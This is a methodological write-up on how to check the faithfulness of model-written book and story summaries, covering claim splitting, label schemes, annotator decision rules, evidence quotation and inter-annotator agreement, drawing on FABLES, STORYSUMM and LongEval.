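*Averaging Bias* measured how often this might happen. Five models checked the separate claims from sentences that people had labelled faithful. All five agreed that at least one claim was unsupported in 13.9% of these sentences in TofuEval and 9.8% in MSumBench. A manual review of 10 of the flagged sentences from each collection confirmed errors in 4 from TofuEval and 5 from MSumBench. Finer splitting therefore exposed real errors that people had missed, but the other 11 sentences were false alarms, some of which the splitting itself may have caused.

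#### What it loses

The opening phrase of the sentence about Mara implies that she leaves out of guilt. Suppose that in the novel she leaves because the ferry company dismisses her. The coarse version keeps the implied reason, so a careful annotator could catch the mistake. The medium and fine versions state her guilt and her departure separately, with no claim connecting them. When claims are split this way, a summary that gets the events right could score well even if every motive is wrong.

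The remedy is to make the connection its own claim, such as "Mara leaves the island because she blames herself for her brother's drowning." This also has a drawback, because the claim repeats two facts that appear elsewhere in the list. If Mara never left the island, the summary would lose two points for one mistake. Researchers can prevent this by instructing annotators to judge only the connection when another claim already covers the facts.

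For book summaries, one event, state or motive per claim is a sensible size. This is close to the clause-sized units used by Krishna and colleagues, who found whole sentences "overloaded with information". They did not split further into single names and numbers because labelling those would have cost too much. Their experiment compared labelling clauses with rating whole summaries, so it does not show that clauses work better than sentences. The argument for clauses is based on examples like claim 11, where two events share one label.

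### Adding context without adding new claims

A claim can also be too small to identify what it is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a model crediting the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal won at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a document about someone else of that name could appear to confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her date of birth and club as well would be too much, since few documents about her would mention every detail, and the claim would fail for reasons unrelated to the medal.

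Gunjal and Durrett call a claim with the right amount of context a molecular fact. It has to meet two criteria:

- **Decontextuality:** on its own, the claim means the same as it did in the original text.
- **Minimality:** of all the wordings that achieve this, it is the one that the largest number of evidence documents fully support.

When the source is a single book, the second criterion suggests choosing a detail that the book makes clear throughout. For example, "Mara, the ferry pilot" is a better description than one that depends on a passing remark in chapter 9.

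Gunjal and Durrett tested how often adding context to a supported fact makes an automatic checker reject it. They split 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers into atomic facts and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the facts to stand alone, using one prompt that left it fairly free to add information and another that was stricter. For instance, one fact was that an album came out in 2018, and the rewritten version added that it was a compilation. They then generated evidence that supported the original fact but left out the added one. The checker accepted the original and rejected the rewritten version for 13.4% of claims with the freer prompt and 3.9% with the stricter one. After reviewing these cases by hand, they judged that the rewritten version contained too much information in 72.5% of those from the freer prompt and 43.8% of those from the stricter one.

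Multiplying these figures gives about 9.7% of all claims for the freer prompt and 1.7% for the stricter one. The average is about 6%, or one or two claims in a list of 24. The evidence was artificial and built to expose this weakness, so the rate in a real book could well be lower. The difference between the prompts is still a good reason to tell the splitter to add only what is needed to identify a person, place or event.

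Their own method has two steps. The model first decides whether the main name in the claim is ambiguous and what kind of detail would settle it, such as a profession or a birth year. It then adds only that detail. The first step relies on the model's knowledge of people who share the name, which doesn't help with the characters in a new novel. If a family saga has three generations of Josephs, someone who has read the book needs to identify the ambiguous names. That reader can add "the grandfather" where the summary makes clear which Joseph it means. If the summary leaves it unclear, the claim should stay unclear, because choosing the right Joseph would improve on the summary being checked.

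### Comparing splitters

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several splitters to the same model-written biographies from FActScore and found that the scores varied with the splitter. Differences in score between two studies may therefore come from the splitters rather than the models that wrote the texts.

"A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition" compares methods of splitting text into claims using DecompScore, the number of claims per biography that the original sentences support. A prompt from a study of Wikipedia claims scored lowest, with 20.0, and FActScore's own prompt scored about 32. The highest score, 42.3, went to a prompt with examples split by hand into the smallest possible statements, each giving one property of a thing or one relation between two things. This idea comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's theory of logical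 atomism.

Wanner and colleagues treat a higher DecompScore as better, especially when reading the claims confirms that they are small and cover the text. A drawback for book summaries is that the measure rewards obvious and repetitive claims as long as the sentence supports them. They noticed that FActScore's claims often repeat one another, each adding a little more information, as in "Mara leaves", "Mara leaves the island" and "Mara leaves the island in spring". If Mara never leaves, that one error makes all three claims false.

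Their results are more useful as a guide to writing prompts. FActScore's prompt and another with different instructions but the same examples produced similar claims, and identical ones for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Cutting the fixed examples from seven to one changed the average by only 1.3 claims per biography. How the examples were split seems to have mattered more than their number or the wording of the instruction. These tests used biographies and the models of the time, so newer models may respond more to instructions. Even so, someone who wants claims of a certain size should include an example or two of fiction split that way, which the FABLES prompt did not do.

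Wanner and colleagues also recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. This raised the FActScore in most of the 84 comparisons and lowered it in 4. On average, the filter removed 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography that their own method produced. It removed about 4 per biography from a method based on grammatical analysis, which had produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

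The number of claims also depends on which model does the splitting. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), six models extracted claims from source articles. GPT-4o averaged 22.4 claims per article, while the others averaged between 14 and 16. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced the same number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more for the rest.

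A fair comparison of summarizers uses one splitter, with one prompt, for every summary. Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-4. A fair comparison of splitters also needs a common prompt. *CREDENCE* used one for all its models because model-specific prompts had created an unfair gap of up to 0.14 in its F1-based measure of quality. Any published score should come with the splitting model, the full prompt and the average number of claims per sentence.

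### Whether splitting is worth the trouble

Splitting claims improved fact-checking in some studies and worsened it in others, as *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of automatic fact-checkers, split each claim into smaller facts, usually two to four, and counted the claim as supported only if every fact was. This made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialized checkers, but it multiplied the cost by two to four. *MiniCheck* therefore advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

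The size of the claims may explain some of these results. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some verifiers perform better on larger claims than those FActScore's prompt produces. It proposes training a small additional model to adjust the splitting to suit the verifier. A prompt that works well with one verifier may therefore work poorly for another, or for human readers.

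In STORYSUMM, Subbiah and colleagues had people label whole sentences, citing earlier work that found little benefit in atomic claims. Their summaries averaged only 139 words. Annotators also had to write a short reason whenever they marked a sentence unfaithful, which often identifies the faulty detail without splitting the sentence. Labelling whole sentences avoids all the splitting errors described above, and the annotator sees each statement in its original context.

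Checking whole sentences is probably the better method for a short summary in plain sentences, but book summaries tend to be longer and denser. In GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals*, one sentence covers Iris's journey, her brother's disappearance, his enlistment and her mother's death. A single label for that sentence would give little information about what the model got wrong, and an annotator could easily overlook one false detail among several true ones. The results from *MiniCheck* don't establish which method is better for summaries like this, because they measure whether an automatic checker reaches the right overall verdict, while claim-by-claim checking is also meant to show which details are wrong.

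Splitting also helps only if the checker looks for evidence on each claim separately. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved automatic verification only when each small claim came with its own matching evidence. Giving the verifier the same evidence for every part of the original claim helped little and sometimes made the results worse. In a novel, the passages relevant to two halves of one summary sentence may be hundreds of pages apart.

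## Labelling each claim and finding the evidence

Once the claim list is ready, an annotator compares each claim with the book, chooses a label and records the evidence. Two people who agree about what happens in a novel can still choose different labels, so the guidelines need rules for awkward cases before the work starts.

### Choosing the labels

The three basic labels separate claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, but many schemes merge the two. For LongEval, Krishna and colleagues asked annotators only whether the source supported each piece of a summary, yes or no. Their guidelines took examples from a science-fiction story. In one, the summary says Lemuel knocks down Retief, but in the story Retief knocks down Lemuel. In another, the summary says Potter and his team do not trust the Embassy, but the quoted passage never mentions this. The right answer to both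 was "no", although the source contradicts only the first claim.

In STORYSUMM, Subbiah and colleagues added a third option, "N/A, just commentary". For *LC-Eval*, a test of how well models understand long texts, Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues (2025) had annotators check true and false claims against whole books. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of how to trace summaries back to their sources, uses the labels full support, partial support, no support and "unclear". Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the most detailed scheme in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, applying seven labels to 2,044 sentences from summaries of short documents.

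| Scheme | Labels | Label for a contradicted claim | Label for an absent claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic labels | Correct, contradicted, absent | Contradicted | Absent |
| Kim and colleagues | Faithful, unfaithful, partial support, can't verify | Unfaithful | Unfaithful or can't verify |
| Krishna and colleagues | Yes, no | No | No |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Yes, no, just commentary | No | No |
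| Jubair and colleagues | True, false | False | False |
| *Where did you get that?* | Full support, partial support, no support, unclear | No support | No support |
| *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* | No error, out-of-article, entity, relation or sentence error | Entity, relation or sentence error | Out-of-article error |
| Ding and colleagues | Explicitly supported, implicitly supported, contradicting, fabricated, out-dependent, ambiguous, no-fact | Contradicting | Fabricated, or out-dependent if outside knowledge confirms it |

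The FABLES labels do not distinguish claims that contradict the book from claims that the book doesn't support. "Unfaithful" means that a claim misrepresents the narrative, and "can't verify" means that the annotator could not determine whether it does. A claim with no basis in the book could receive either label. Kim and colleagues later coded the reasons annotators had given for calling claims unfaithful. Direct contradictions made up 50.5%, indirect contradictions 30.1% and a lack of support 19.4%.

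Their breakdown by model implies a higher share for lack of support, about 26% after weighting by the number of claims, so the exact figure is uncertain. The share ranged from zero for Claude 3 Opus (12 claims) to 40.8% for GPT-4 Turbo (48 claims). These samples are small, but merging the two labels would hide any such difference. Keeping them separate distinguishes summarizers that often misread the book and contradict it from those that mostly make up claims that aren't in the book.

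A practical set of labels for books is correct, contradicted, absent, partial support and unresolved. "Unresolved" is for claims the annotator cannot settle. Without it, claims for which the annotator could not find evidence get the same label as claims that have no basis in the book. Researchers can merge the labels later to compare their results with a yes/no study. Splitting a "no" into more specific labels would require going back to the annotators' comments or the book.

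### A decision order for annotators

Ding and colleagues arranged their labels in a decision tree, so that annotators answered a series of small questions instead of choosing among seven labels at once. Their software recorded the answers and accepted a label only if it was consistent with them. A version for books could work like this:

1. Read the claim next to the summary sentence it came from. If it states nothing, send it back to the person who checks the splitting. If it only interprets the book, mark it as a theme.
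2. If the claim has two plausible meanings, follow the remaining steps for each. If the results differ, record both and mark the claim ambiguous.
3. Find the main statement by setting aside details of time, place and manner and any descriptions of people.
4. If the book as a whole states or clearly implies the main statement, it is correct. Go to step 7.
5. If a passage cannot be true together with the main statement, the claim is contradicted.
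6. If a search finds neither support nor conflict, the claim is absent. Note whether outside sources settle the question, but do not change the label.
7. Check the details in the same way. If they all hold, the claim is correct. If any of them fails, the claim has partial support. Name the faulty detail and note whether it is contradicted or absent.
8. If the question is still open after a fixed time, mark the claim unresolved and give it to a second reader.

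FABLES annotators labelled all four of the following claims unfaithful. The decision order separates them.

| Claim | Annotator's reason | Label under the decision order |
|---|---|---|
| Maggie had a brief affair with a doctor named Danny in Bangkok. | The book states that they are married. | Contradicted, if they were already married |
| Maggie is a skilled assassin as well as a former intelligence officer. | Nothing in the book really supports this. | Absent |
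| *Wildfire* is the first book in its series. | The book does not give its place, but it is the second. | Absent, with a note that outside sources contradict it |
| Forest is torn between protecting Iris and confronting his past actions. | He makes no real effort to confront his past. | Absent, unless a passage shows the conflict |

*(Claims and reasons shortened.)*

The label for the first claim depends on when Maggie and Danny married. If they were already married in Bangkok, they were not having an affair. If they had an affair first and married later, only "brief" is wrong, so the claim has partial support. The annotator's reason does not include when they married, so the next reader would have to look it up.

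In the second case, the book may have no passage showing that Maggie is not an assassin, so "contradicted" would be too strong. The annotator's word "really" suggests that the book may contain some weak evidence that she is one. A good note would identify that evidence and explain why it is not enough.

The claim about *Wildfire* shows why outside knowledge belongs in a note. Ding and colleagues use "out-dependent" only for statements that outside knowledge confirms. In their scheme, "*Wildfire* is the second in the series" would be out-dependent and "*Wildfire* is the first in the series" would be fabricated, although a reader with only the novel has no basis for either statement.

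The annotator rejected the claim about Forest because of what Forest does, but the claim is about what he feels. A person can feel torn and still do nothing. The annotator should look for passages that show Forest's state of mind, and a second reader should check the result. Kim and colleagues classed the annotator's objection as subjective.

### How much inference counts as support

The usual definition of faithfulness accepts what a source heavily implies. Ding and colleagues set a higher bar. If *D* is the document, *E* is outside knowledge and *s* is the summary sentence, their main labels are:

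- **Supported:** *D* logically implies *s*. The support is explicit if every event, relation and state in *s* has an equivalent in *D*, and implicit otherwise.
- **Contradicting:** *D* logically implies that *s* is false.
- **Out-dependent:** *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do.
- **Fabricated:** *D* does not contradict *s*, and *D* and *E* together do not imply it.

For example, one document reports that Osaka, host of the 2007 athletics world championships, "was also awarded" the event without a bidding process. The summary says that it is not the first time the event has been awarded this way. No sentence in the document states this directly, but it follows from the Osaka example, so the support is implicit.

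Logical implication is too strict a test for most statements about motives. In the invented novel from the worked example, after her brother drowns, Mara gives up the ferry's wheel and cannot face his widow. These facts do not logically imply that she blames herself. A more useful test is to write down the passages, explain how they lead to the claim, and look for another explanation that fits equally well. A new fear of water would explain why Mara gives up the wheel but not why she avoids the widow, while guilt explains both, so the claim passes.

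This test also helps with real cases, such as the FABLES claim that a character called Dean stirs up tensions with Fawn, a palace server. The annotator replied that the scene only shows another character, Rennick, being protective of Amelia. That explanation fits the scene, so the inference fails.

Labelling a claim "contradicted" requires the same standard of proof as labelling it "correct". Another claim was that Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. The annotator wrote that they have none, because Jack comes from a wealthy home and Alex does not live a sheltered life like his. But the annotator also admitted that the book reveals little about Alex's background. People from different backgrounds can have experiences in common, so "absent" is the safer label.

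Annotators can be too literal as well. In one STORYSUMM story, Margaret Scott curses the narrator's father, and the narrator, Hope, suffers the effects. The summary described Hope as a victim of the curse. GPT-4 flagged this as a possible error, and the annotators agreed that it was one. Subbiah and colleagues overruled them because Hope herself says that Margaret cursed her to this life.

The annotators saw GPT-4's objection before they decided, which probably influenced them. Jubair and colleagues ran a similar risk by giving annotators claims already sorted into true and false lists. Annotators should choose a label before they see anyone else's.

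### Outside knowledge

Ding and colleagues give the example of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who had collected six green jackets. One summary credited him with six wins in the Masters Tournament. This is correct, but readers can tell only if they know that the winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences in their data depended on such outside knowledge, and annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each one. The meanings of ordinary words did not count as outside knowledge.

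*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a more lenient rule. Its annotators check the source first, but can consult credible references for general knowledge that the source takes for granted, so the sentence about the Masters would probably pass.

A summary of a novel should use outside knowledge only to help readers understand the text, not to add to it or correct it. If a character in a novel set in 1918 celebrates the Armistice, the summary can mention the end of the First World War. If the author moves the Armistice to 1919, the summary should keep that date. It should leave out the book's place in a series unless the book itself gives it, because readers can follow the story without it.

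### Themes and commentary

Subbiah and colleagues told STORYSUMM annotators to ignore commentary, meaning sentences that interpret a story instead of describing its plot. They tested candidates on a story and hired only those who answered every question correctly. The correct answer was "N/A" for a summary sentence saying that the story "reflects the enduring bonds of friendship", and "inconsistent" for a sentence mentioning a promotion that was not in the story.

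This rule saves annotators from arguing about interpretation, but it can hide mistakes, such as the invented digital-age themes in one FABLES summary.

Many claims also combine a theme with the plot. One claim from GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals* combines Iris's search for Forest and Roman with the theme of human resilience. The annotator can check the search in the usual way, but not the theme. The simplest solution is to split such a claim in two.

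Claims about a book's form, such as its chronology, point of view or setting, should get ordinary labels rather than be treated as themes. They describe the book as a whole, but they have right and wrong answers. For example, one claim in FABLES was that a narrative was non-linear, with flashbacks and alternate worlds, and the annotator replied that it was largely linear.

For real themes, a lenient rule works best. The annotator accepts a theme if at least two scenes from different parts of the book support it, and rejects it if the book does not deal with the subject or contradicts the claim. One FABLES annotator knew at once whether a book dealt with "the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a quotation to prove it, and naming two scenes is easier. Researchers should report the labels for themes separately, so that vague praise of a novel's "resilience" does not raise the summary's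 score for claims about the plot.

### Partly true claims

FABLES annotators labelled 417 claims "partial support" and only 248 "unfaithful", so the boundary between these labels affects many claims. Kim and colleagues defined partial support as partial corroboration by the narrative, which does not specify how large the false part can be. Annotators also found that these claims needed more detailed evidence. *Where did you get that?* defines partial support as some information being supported and the rest missing, which does not clearly cover a claim with a contradicted detail. Under LongEval's yes/no rule, one unsupported fact makes the answer "no".

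The main-statement rule gives a clearer boundary between partial support and contradiction. In one STORYSUMM story, a character trades a gold coin for 3 silver coins, but the summary gives the number as 15. The claim has partial support because the trade does happen. By contrast, one FABLES claim was that Phillip Hardwicke, a wealthy businessman believed dead, turns out to be alive. The annotator replied that Bella Hardwicke is the one who is alive. The main statement is therefore false, and the label is "contradicted" even if everything else about Phillip is right. If accurate details were enough for partial support, a summarizer could make any false claim partly true by adding a few.

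Some claims contain two main statements and should be split. In another STORYSUMM summary, a gay man turns a woman down and calls her a Karen. In the story, he turns her down, but his husband calls her a Karen. Splitting the claim gives one correct claim and one that the story contradicts.

Annotators also need a reminder to check every detail, because people tend to accept text that is mostly true. *Averaging Bias* examined summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five models had all flagged at least one sentence. A person reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found 61 unfaithful. The original annotators had judged whole summaries, so the problem should be smaller with single claims, but annotators may still miss one wrong date in a long claim.

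Researchers can decide later how partial support affects the final score, as long as the annotator has recorded which detail failed.

### False beliefs and misleading narrators

The formal definitions above work only if the source is consistent. In standard logic, statements that contradict each other imply every statement, so a contradictory source would both support and refute any claim. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by removing self-contradictory documents. A novel with a lying narrator contradicts itself by design, so annotators have to judge claims against the book as a whole.

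In one STORYSUMM story, a small terrier often hears "I'll see you tomorrow" and concludes that his name is Tomorrow. The summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow". This claim is false because the reader can tell that the dog is mistaken. "The terrier believes that his name is Tomorrow" would be correct.

The opposite mistake is to give a character knowledge that only the reader has. In one summary, a dog learns that a girl has gone to hospital. The reader can infer this from an alarm and a screeching van, but the dog can't. When a claim uses a verb such as "learns", "realizes" or "discovers", annotators should check both that the fact is true and that the character knows it.

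A narrator can mislead without stating anything false. Another STORYSUMM narrator spends Valentine's Day dreaming of a woman and her heart, and at the end he kills her and eats her heart. According to one summary, he "dreams of finding love", which the opening seems to support. The annotators missed this error, though it is obvious once someone points it out. Annotators should therefore recheck claims about a character's intentions against the ending.

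Some novels never reveal whether the narrator is telling the truth. If a summary presents one interpretation of such a novel as fact, the claim counts as absent, because the book does not establish it. A claim that the narrator may have committed a crime would be correct if the novel leaves that possibility open.

### Claims that are true only for part of the story

GPT-4's claim list for *Divine Rivals* includes the claim that Roman Kitt is engaged to Elinor Little. According to Claude 3 Opus's summary, he later breaks off the engagement. If both are right, the claim is true early in the novel and false by the end. Annotators should judge it at the point in the story where the summary it came from places it, so they need to see that summary as well as the claim.

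If the summary places an event at the wrong time, the claim has an error even if the event happens. In a STORYSUMM story, Daniel wakes up in hospital twice and agrees to go to rehab the second time, but the summary has him agree the first time. The claim has partial support because he does agree to go.

A claim can also be mainly about when something happens. According to one FABLES claim, the magic of royal fae in *Viciously Yours* "manifests after twenty-five years". The annotator replied that royal fae are born with magic, which reaches full strength at 25. The claim is mainly about when the magic first appears, so it is contradicted. Words such as "always", "first" and "finally" need the same careful checking.

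If the summary doesn't indicate which part of the book a claim refers to, a sensible default is to accept the claim if it holds for a substantial part of the book, and to add a note. The order of events needs a separate check, because every claim can be correct even if the list presents events in the wrong order.

### Why absence is hard to establish

A single passage can show that a claim is correct or contradicted, but to show that a claim is absent from the book, the annotator has to rule out support anywhere in it and has no passage to quote. FABLES annotators could not cite evidence for or against 107 of the 3,158 claims (3.4%). They labelled only 71 claims "can't verify", so at least 36 of the claims without evidence had some other label.

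Even in short stories, this kind of error is hard to find without careful reading. In one STORYSUMM story, a beam of light pulls the narrator into the sky, and the narrator can still taste a gas station coke. The summary describes a man abducted "from his car". The gas station makes a car seem likely, but Subbiah and colleagues found no evidence that he was in one. An annotator can reread a story this short in a few minutes, but has to rely on memory and searching to check a 75,000-word novel.

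Claims about events that never happen cause a related problem. One FABLES claim was that Patricia Liu finds out that June has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts her. The annotator replied that Patricia never confronts June. Some annotators would label this claim "contradicted" because they know the scene is not in the book, while others would label it "absent". A fixed rule prevents this disagreement. A claim is "contradicted" only if a passage conflicts with it, such as a later scene in which Patricia still suspects nothing, and otherwise it is "absent".

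A failed search can also produce a false "absent". In *Divine Rivals*, Roman is also Iris's mysterious pen pal, Carver, so a search for "Roman" would miss passages that use only the other name. Before choosing "absent", an annotator should:

- search for each character's full name, nicknames and aliases
- search for the event or object, using several synonyms
- reread the scene where the information would belong, and the ending
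- record the search terms and the chapters reread.

A record of the search lets a second reader extend it without starting again. Researchers can also test how reliable the "absent" label is by adding true claims whose only support is an obscure passage. If annotators mark 3 out of 20 such claims absent, they are probably missing support for some of the summarizer's claims too.

### Quoting the evidence

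Kim and colleagues asked annotators to explain their labels and quote relevant passages. The quotations ranged from 5 to 2,435 tokens and averaged 195. For claims labelled unfaithful, the researchers checked whether the evidence covered every part of the annotator's reasoning. They report complete coverage as 51.6% in the text but 56.1% in a table. The table also lists partial coverage (34.7%), irrelevant evidence (1.5%) and no evidence (7.7%). Its four figures add up to 100%, so 56.1% is probably right.

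In 56% of the cases with partial coverage, and in all those with no evidence, the annotator could not find a relevant passage. Better instructions would help only with the other 44% of the partial-coverage cases.

Even relevant quotations often would not convince someone who had not read the book, because the claims used names and the quoted passages often used pronouns. For example, "She never forgave him for it" proves little unless the reader knows who "she" and "him" are and what he did. Annotators would have had to quote much longer passages to include the names.

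The annotator can solve much of this problem with a short note that quotes the key sentence, gives the chapter and identifies the people in square brackets, as in "She [Mara] never forgave him [the ferry owner]". For an inference, the annotator should quote each passage it depends on and explain the connection in a sentence. For an absent claim, the search record replaces the quotation. Ding and colleagues required annotators to give both evidence and reasoning whenever they labelled a sentence unfaithful, which lets a reviewer check the label without repeating all the work.

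Requiring full evidence for every claim would take a lot of work, and most claims about a typical book are correct. A reasonable compromise is to require only a chapter reference for straightforward correct claims, and a quotation with an explanation for claims that rely on inference, are only partly supported, or contradict the book.

### Highlighted passages, full reading and keyword search

Annotators spend much of their time finding the relevant passage, so it seems natural to have software highlight likely ones. Krishna and colleagues tested this on science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They first marked the sentence that best supported each of 125 pieces of human-written summaries, and then compared eight programs for finding it. The best, SuperPAL, ranked the marked sentence in its top three 61% of the time and in its top ten 77% of the time. The figures for the second-best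 program were 47% and 71%.

The researchers then altered 50 pieces of summaries by changing names or adding negations, and left another 50 unaltered. Annotators judged whether the story supported each piece. They worked without highlights, with SuperPAL's highlights, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Median time per piece | Median time, first five pieces |
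|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

The highlights saved time at first, but the advantage disappeared as annotators got to know the story. Even highlights chosen by hand did not improve accuracy, so a better program would probably not have helped much. The test was limited because it used swapped names and added negations, which are easier to find than a wrong motive, and stories much shorter than novels. Highlights might save more time in a novel, but a program would also have far more text from which to pick the wrong passage.

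Five annotators who had used highlights on model-written summaries described similar problems, and four found them useful only sometimes. The highlights worked best when a summary was mostly correct and close to the wording of the source. They worked worst when the source did not support the statement, because the program could then highlight only irrelevant passages. Claims that are absent from the source also take the most searching.

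Three of the five said that highlights were not enough to replace reading the source, and two said that they were enough only for some of the stories. One had tried skimming but decided that it was easier to read the whole document first. Four regularly used keyword search, and the fifth used it only for scientific articles. Keyword search worked well for names and distinctive words, but less well for emotions and anything with many synonyms.

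For a book, this means annotators should have read the whole text, preferably shortly before they start. They should use keyword search to confirm details and find quotations. For motives and relationships, returning to the scenes they remember works better, because the relevant words may not appear in the text. If the software does highlight passages, annotators should choose a provisional label first and then check the highlights for evidence against it.

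## How far annotators agree and what they miss

A book summary's score depends on who labelled its claims as well as on which model wrote it. Having a second person label the same claims shows how much the choice of annotator affects the score. Both people can miss the same error, though, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

### Agreement beyond chance

Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the 26 books in FABLES. The original and new annotators both labelled 115 claims, slightly fewer than the average for a single book (3,158 / 26 ≈ 121), and gave the same label to 105 of them (91.3%).

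Most claims in book summaries are faithful, so two annotators who usually chose "faithful" would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa for the 115 claims was 0.621. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

(0.913 − 0.621) / (1 − 0.621) = 0.77

Chance alone would therefore have produced matching labels for about 89 of the 115 claims (77%). The annotators agreed on 16 more than that, out of a possible 26, or about 0.62.

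Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. The counts below are invented, but they reproduce both published figures if we treat every label other than "faithful" as "not faithful".

| | Second annotator: faithful | Second annotator: not faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: faithful | 95 | 9 | 104 |
| First annotator: not faithful | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 96 | 19 | 115 |

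The first annotator calls 90.4% of the claims faithful, and the second 83.5%. If they chose at random at these rates, they would agree on 77.1% of the claims, with both saying "faithful" for 0.904 × 0.835 = 75.5% and "not faithful" for 0.096 × 0.165 = 1.6%.

In this example, of the 20 claims that at least one annotator rejects, both reject only 10. Annotators can therefore agree on 91% of claims and still disagree about half of the possible errors. Readers can check for this when a study publishes the full table of paired labels.

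Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found a more extreme case when annotators looked for errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of their judgments, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.15. At least one annotator reported an error in 2,358 paired judgments, and both did in 313 of these, or 13%.

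Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. If both annotators had used the four labels in the same proportions as annotators did across all of FABLES, chance agreement would have been about 61%, and the same 91.3% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.78. Kappas from studies with different shares of faithful claims are therefore hard to compare.

### What two books can establish

A kappa of 0.621 counts as "substantial" agreement on the usual verbal scale. But with only 115 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.85. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the claims are independent when they come from only two books, and one unusually strict reader could have changed the result.

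Kim and colleagues also tested whether annotators were consistent with themselves. They picked five books at random and compared the first and last summaries that each annotator had labelled. Of 127 claims from the first summaries, 46 had a counterpart with the same meaning in the last ones. In one matching pair, about *Wildfire*, the first claim was that Aurora suffers because of her father's disinterest, and the second was that she struggles with his lack of attention. The annotators gave matching labels to all 46 pairs.

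Finding no mismatches in 46 pairs is good evidence that the annotators were not labelling at random, but the true rate of inconsistency could still be as high as about 6%. The pairs were also probably easier to label than most claims, because a statement that two different models make about a book is likely to be a central fact that both got right. An annotator who called every claim faithful would have passed this test, and so would one who had misunderstood a character from the start.

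### Rating whole summaries or judging clauses

LongEval provides the evidence that annotators agree more closely when they judge small pieces. Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same 120 summaries, with three annotators per summary for each method. One group rated each summary as a whole. The other judged whether each clause was supported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

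| Source texts | Whole-summary ratings | Clause judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying by the models restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

If annotators' errors are independent, averaging their ratings divides the spread by the square root of the number of annotators. For the stories, about seven people rating whole summaries would be needed to match the precision of one person judging clauses, since (18.5 / 6.8)² = 7.4. For the biomedical papers in the second row, it would take between two and three.

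Part of the gap may be due to the annotators rather than the method, because the whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier study with different annotators. Annotators who judged clauses also saw highlighted passages from the source, which may have steered them towards the same answers.

Annotators can also give similar scores without finding the same errors. If one annotator rejects the first four clauses of a 20-clause summary and another rejects the last four, both give it 80% but disagree about eight clauses. Krishna and colleagues therefore also measured agreement on individual clauses. All three annotators gave the same answer for 82% of clauses about stories and 74% of those about biomedical papers, compared with 25% for random answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators, was 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for papers. Clause judgments do seem to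 produce real agreement, at least for stories of about 5,000 words.

### High agreement with missed errors

For STORYSUMM, Subbiah and colleagues checked the same 96 summaries of short stories in three ways. In the first, three Upwork annotators judged each sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.85, which many researchers would accept as proof that the labels were good.

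In the second, three of the researchers labelled each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Before discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. With two possible labels, exactly one of the three pairs agrees whenever the researchers split, so the average agreement between pairs was 0.46 + 0.54/3 = 64%. The researchers eventually passed 55% of the summaries. At that rate, chance agreement would be 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.27, matching the published figure. Whole-summary labels are harder to agree on than sentence labels partly because one overlooked detail changes the label for the whole summary.

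The third protocol used GPT-4 to suggest possible errors. Three new Upwork annotators had to respond to each suggestion before they labelled the summary. Their kappa was also low, at 0.23.

The researchers then combined the results. They treated every summary flagged by the first two protocols as unfaithful, and reviewed the errors from the third by hand. This raised the number of unfaithful summaries from 35 to 60, so the share judged faithful fell from 63.5% to 37.5%.

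| Protocol | Summaries passed (of 96) | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Found by this protocol alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork annotators judging sentences | 61 | 35 | 2 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 53 | 43 | 4 |
| Upwork annotators with GPT-4's suggestions | 31 | 50 | 6 |

The first group had found only 58% of the unfaithful summaries, despite the kappa of 0.85. The errors they missed were often small. In one story, a rescue team's radio comes to life, and the summary adds that the team was about to leave. Only the annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions caught this. But the first group also caught an error that everyone else missed, where a summary switched between pronouns for a male narrator.

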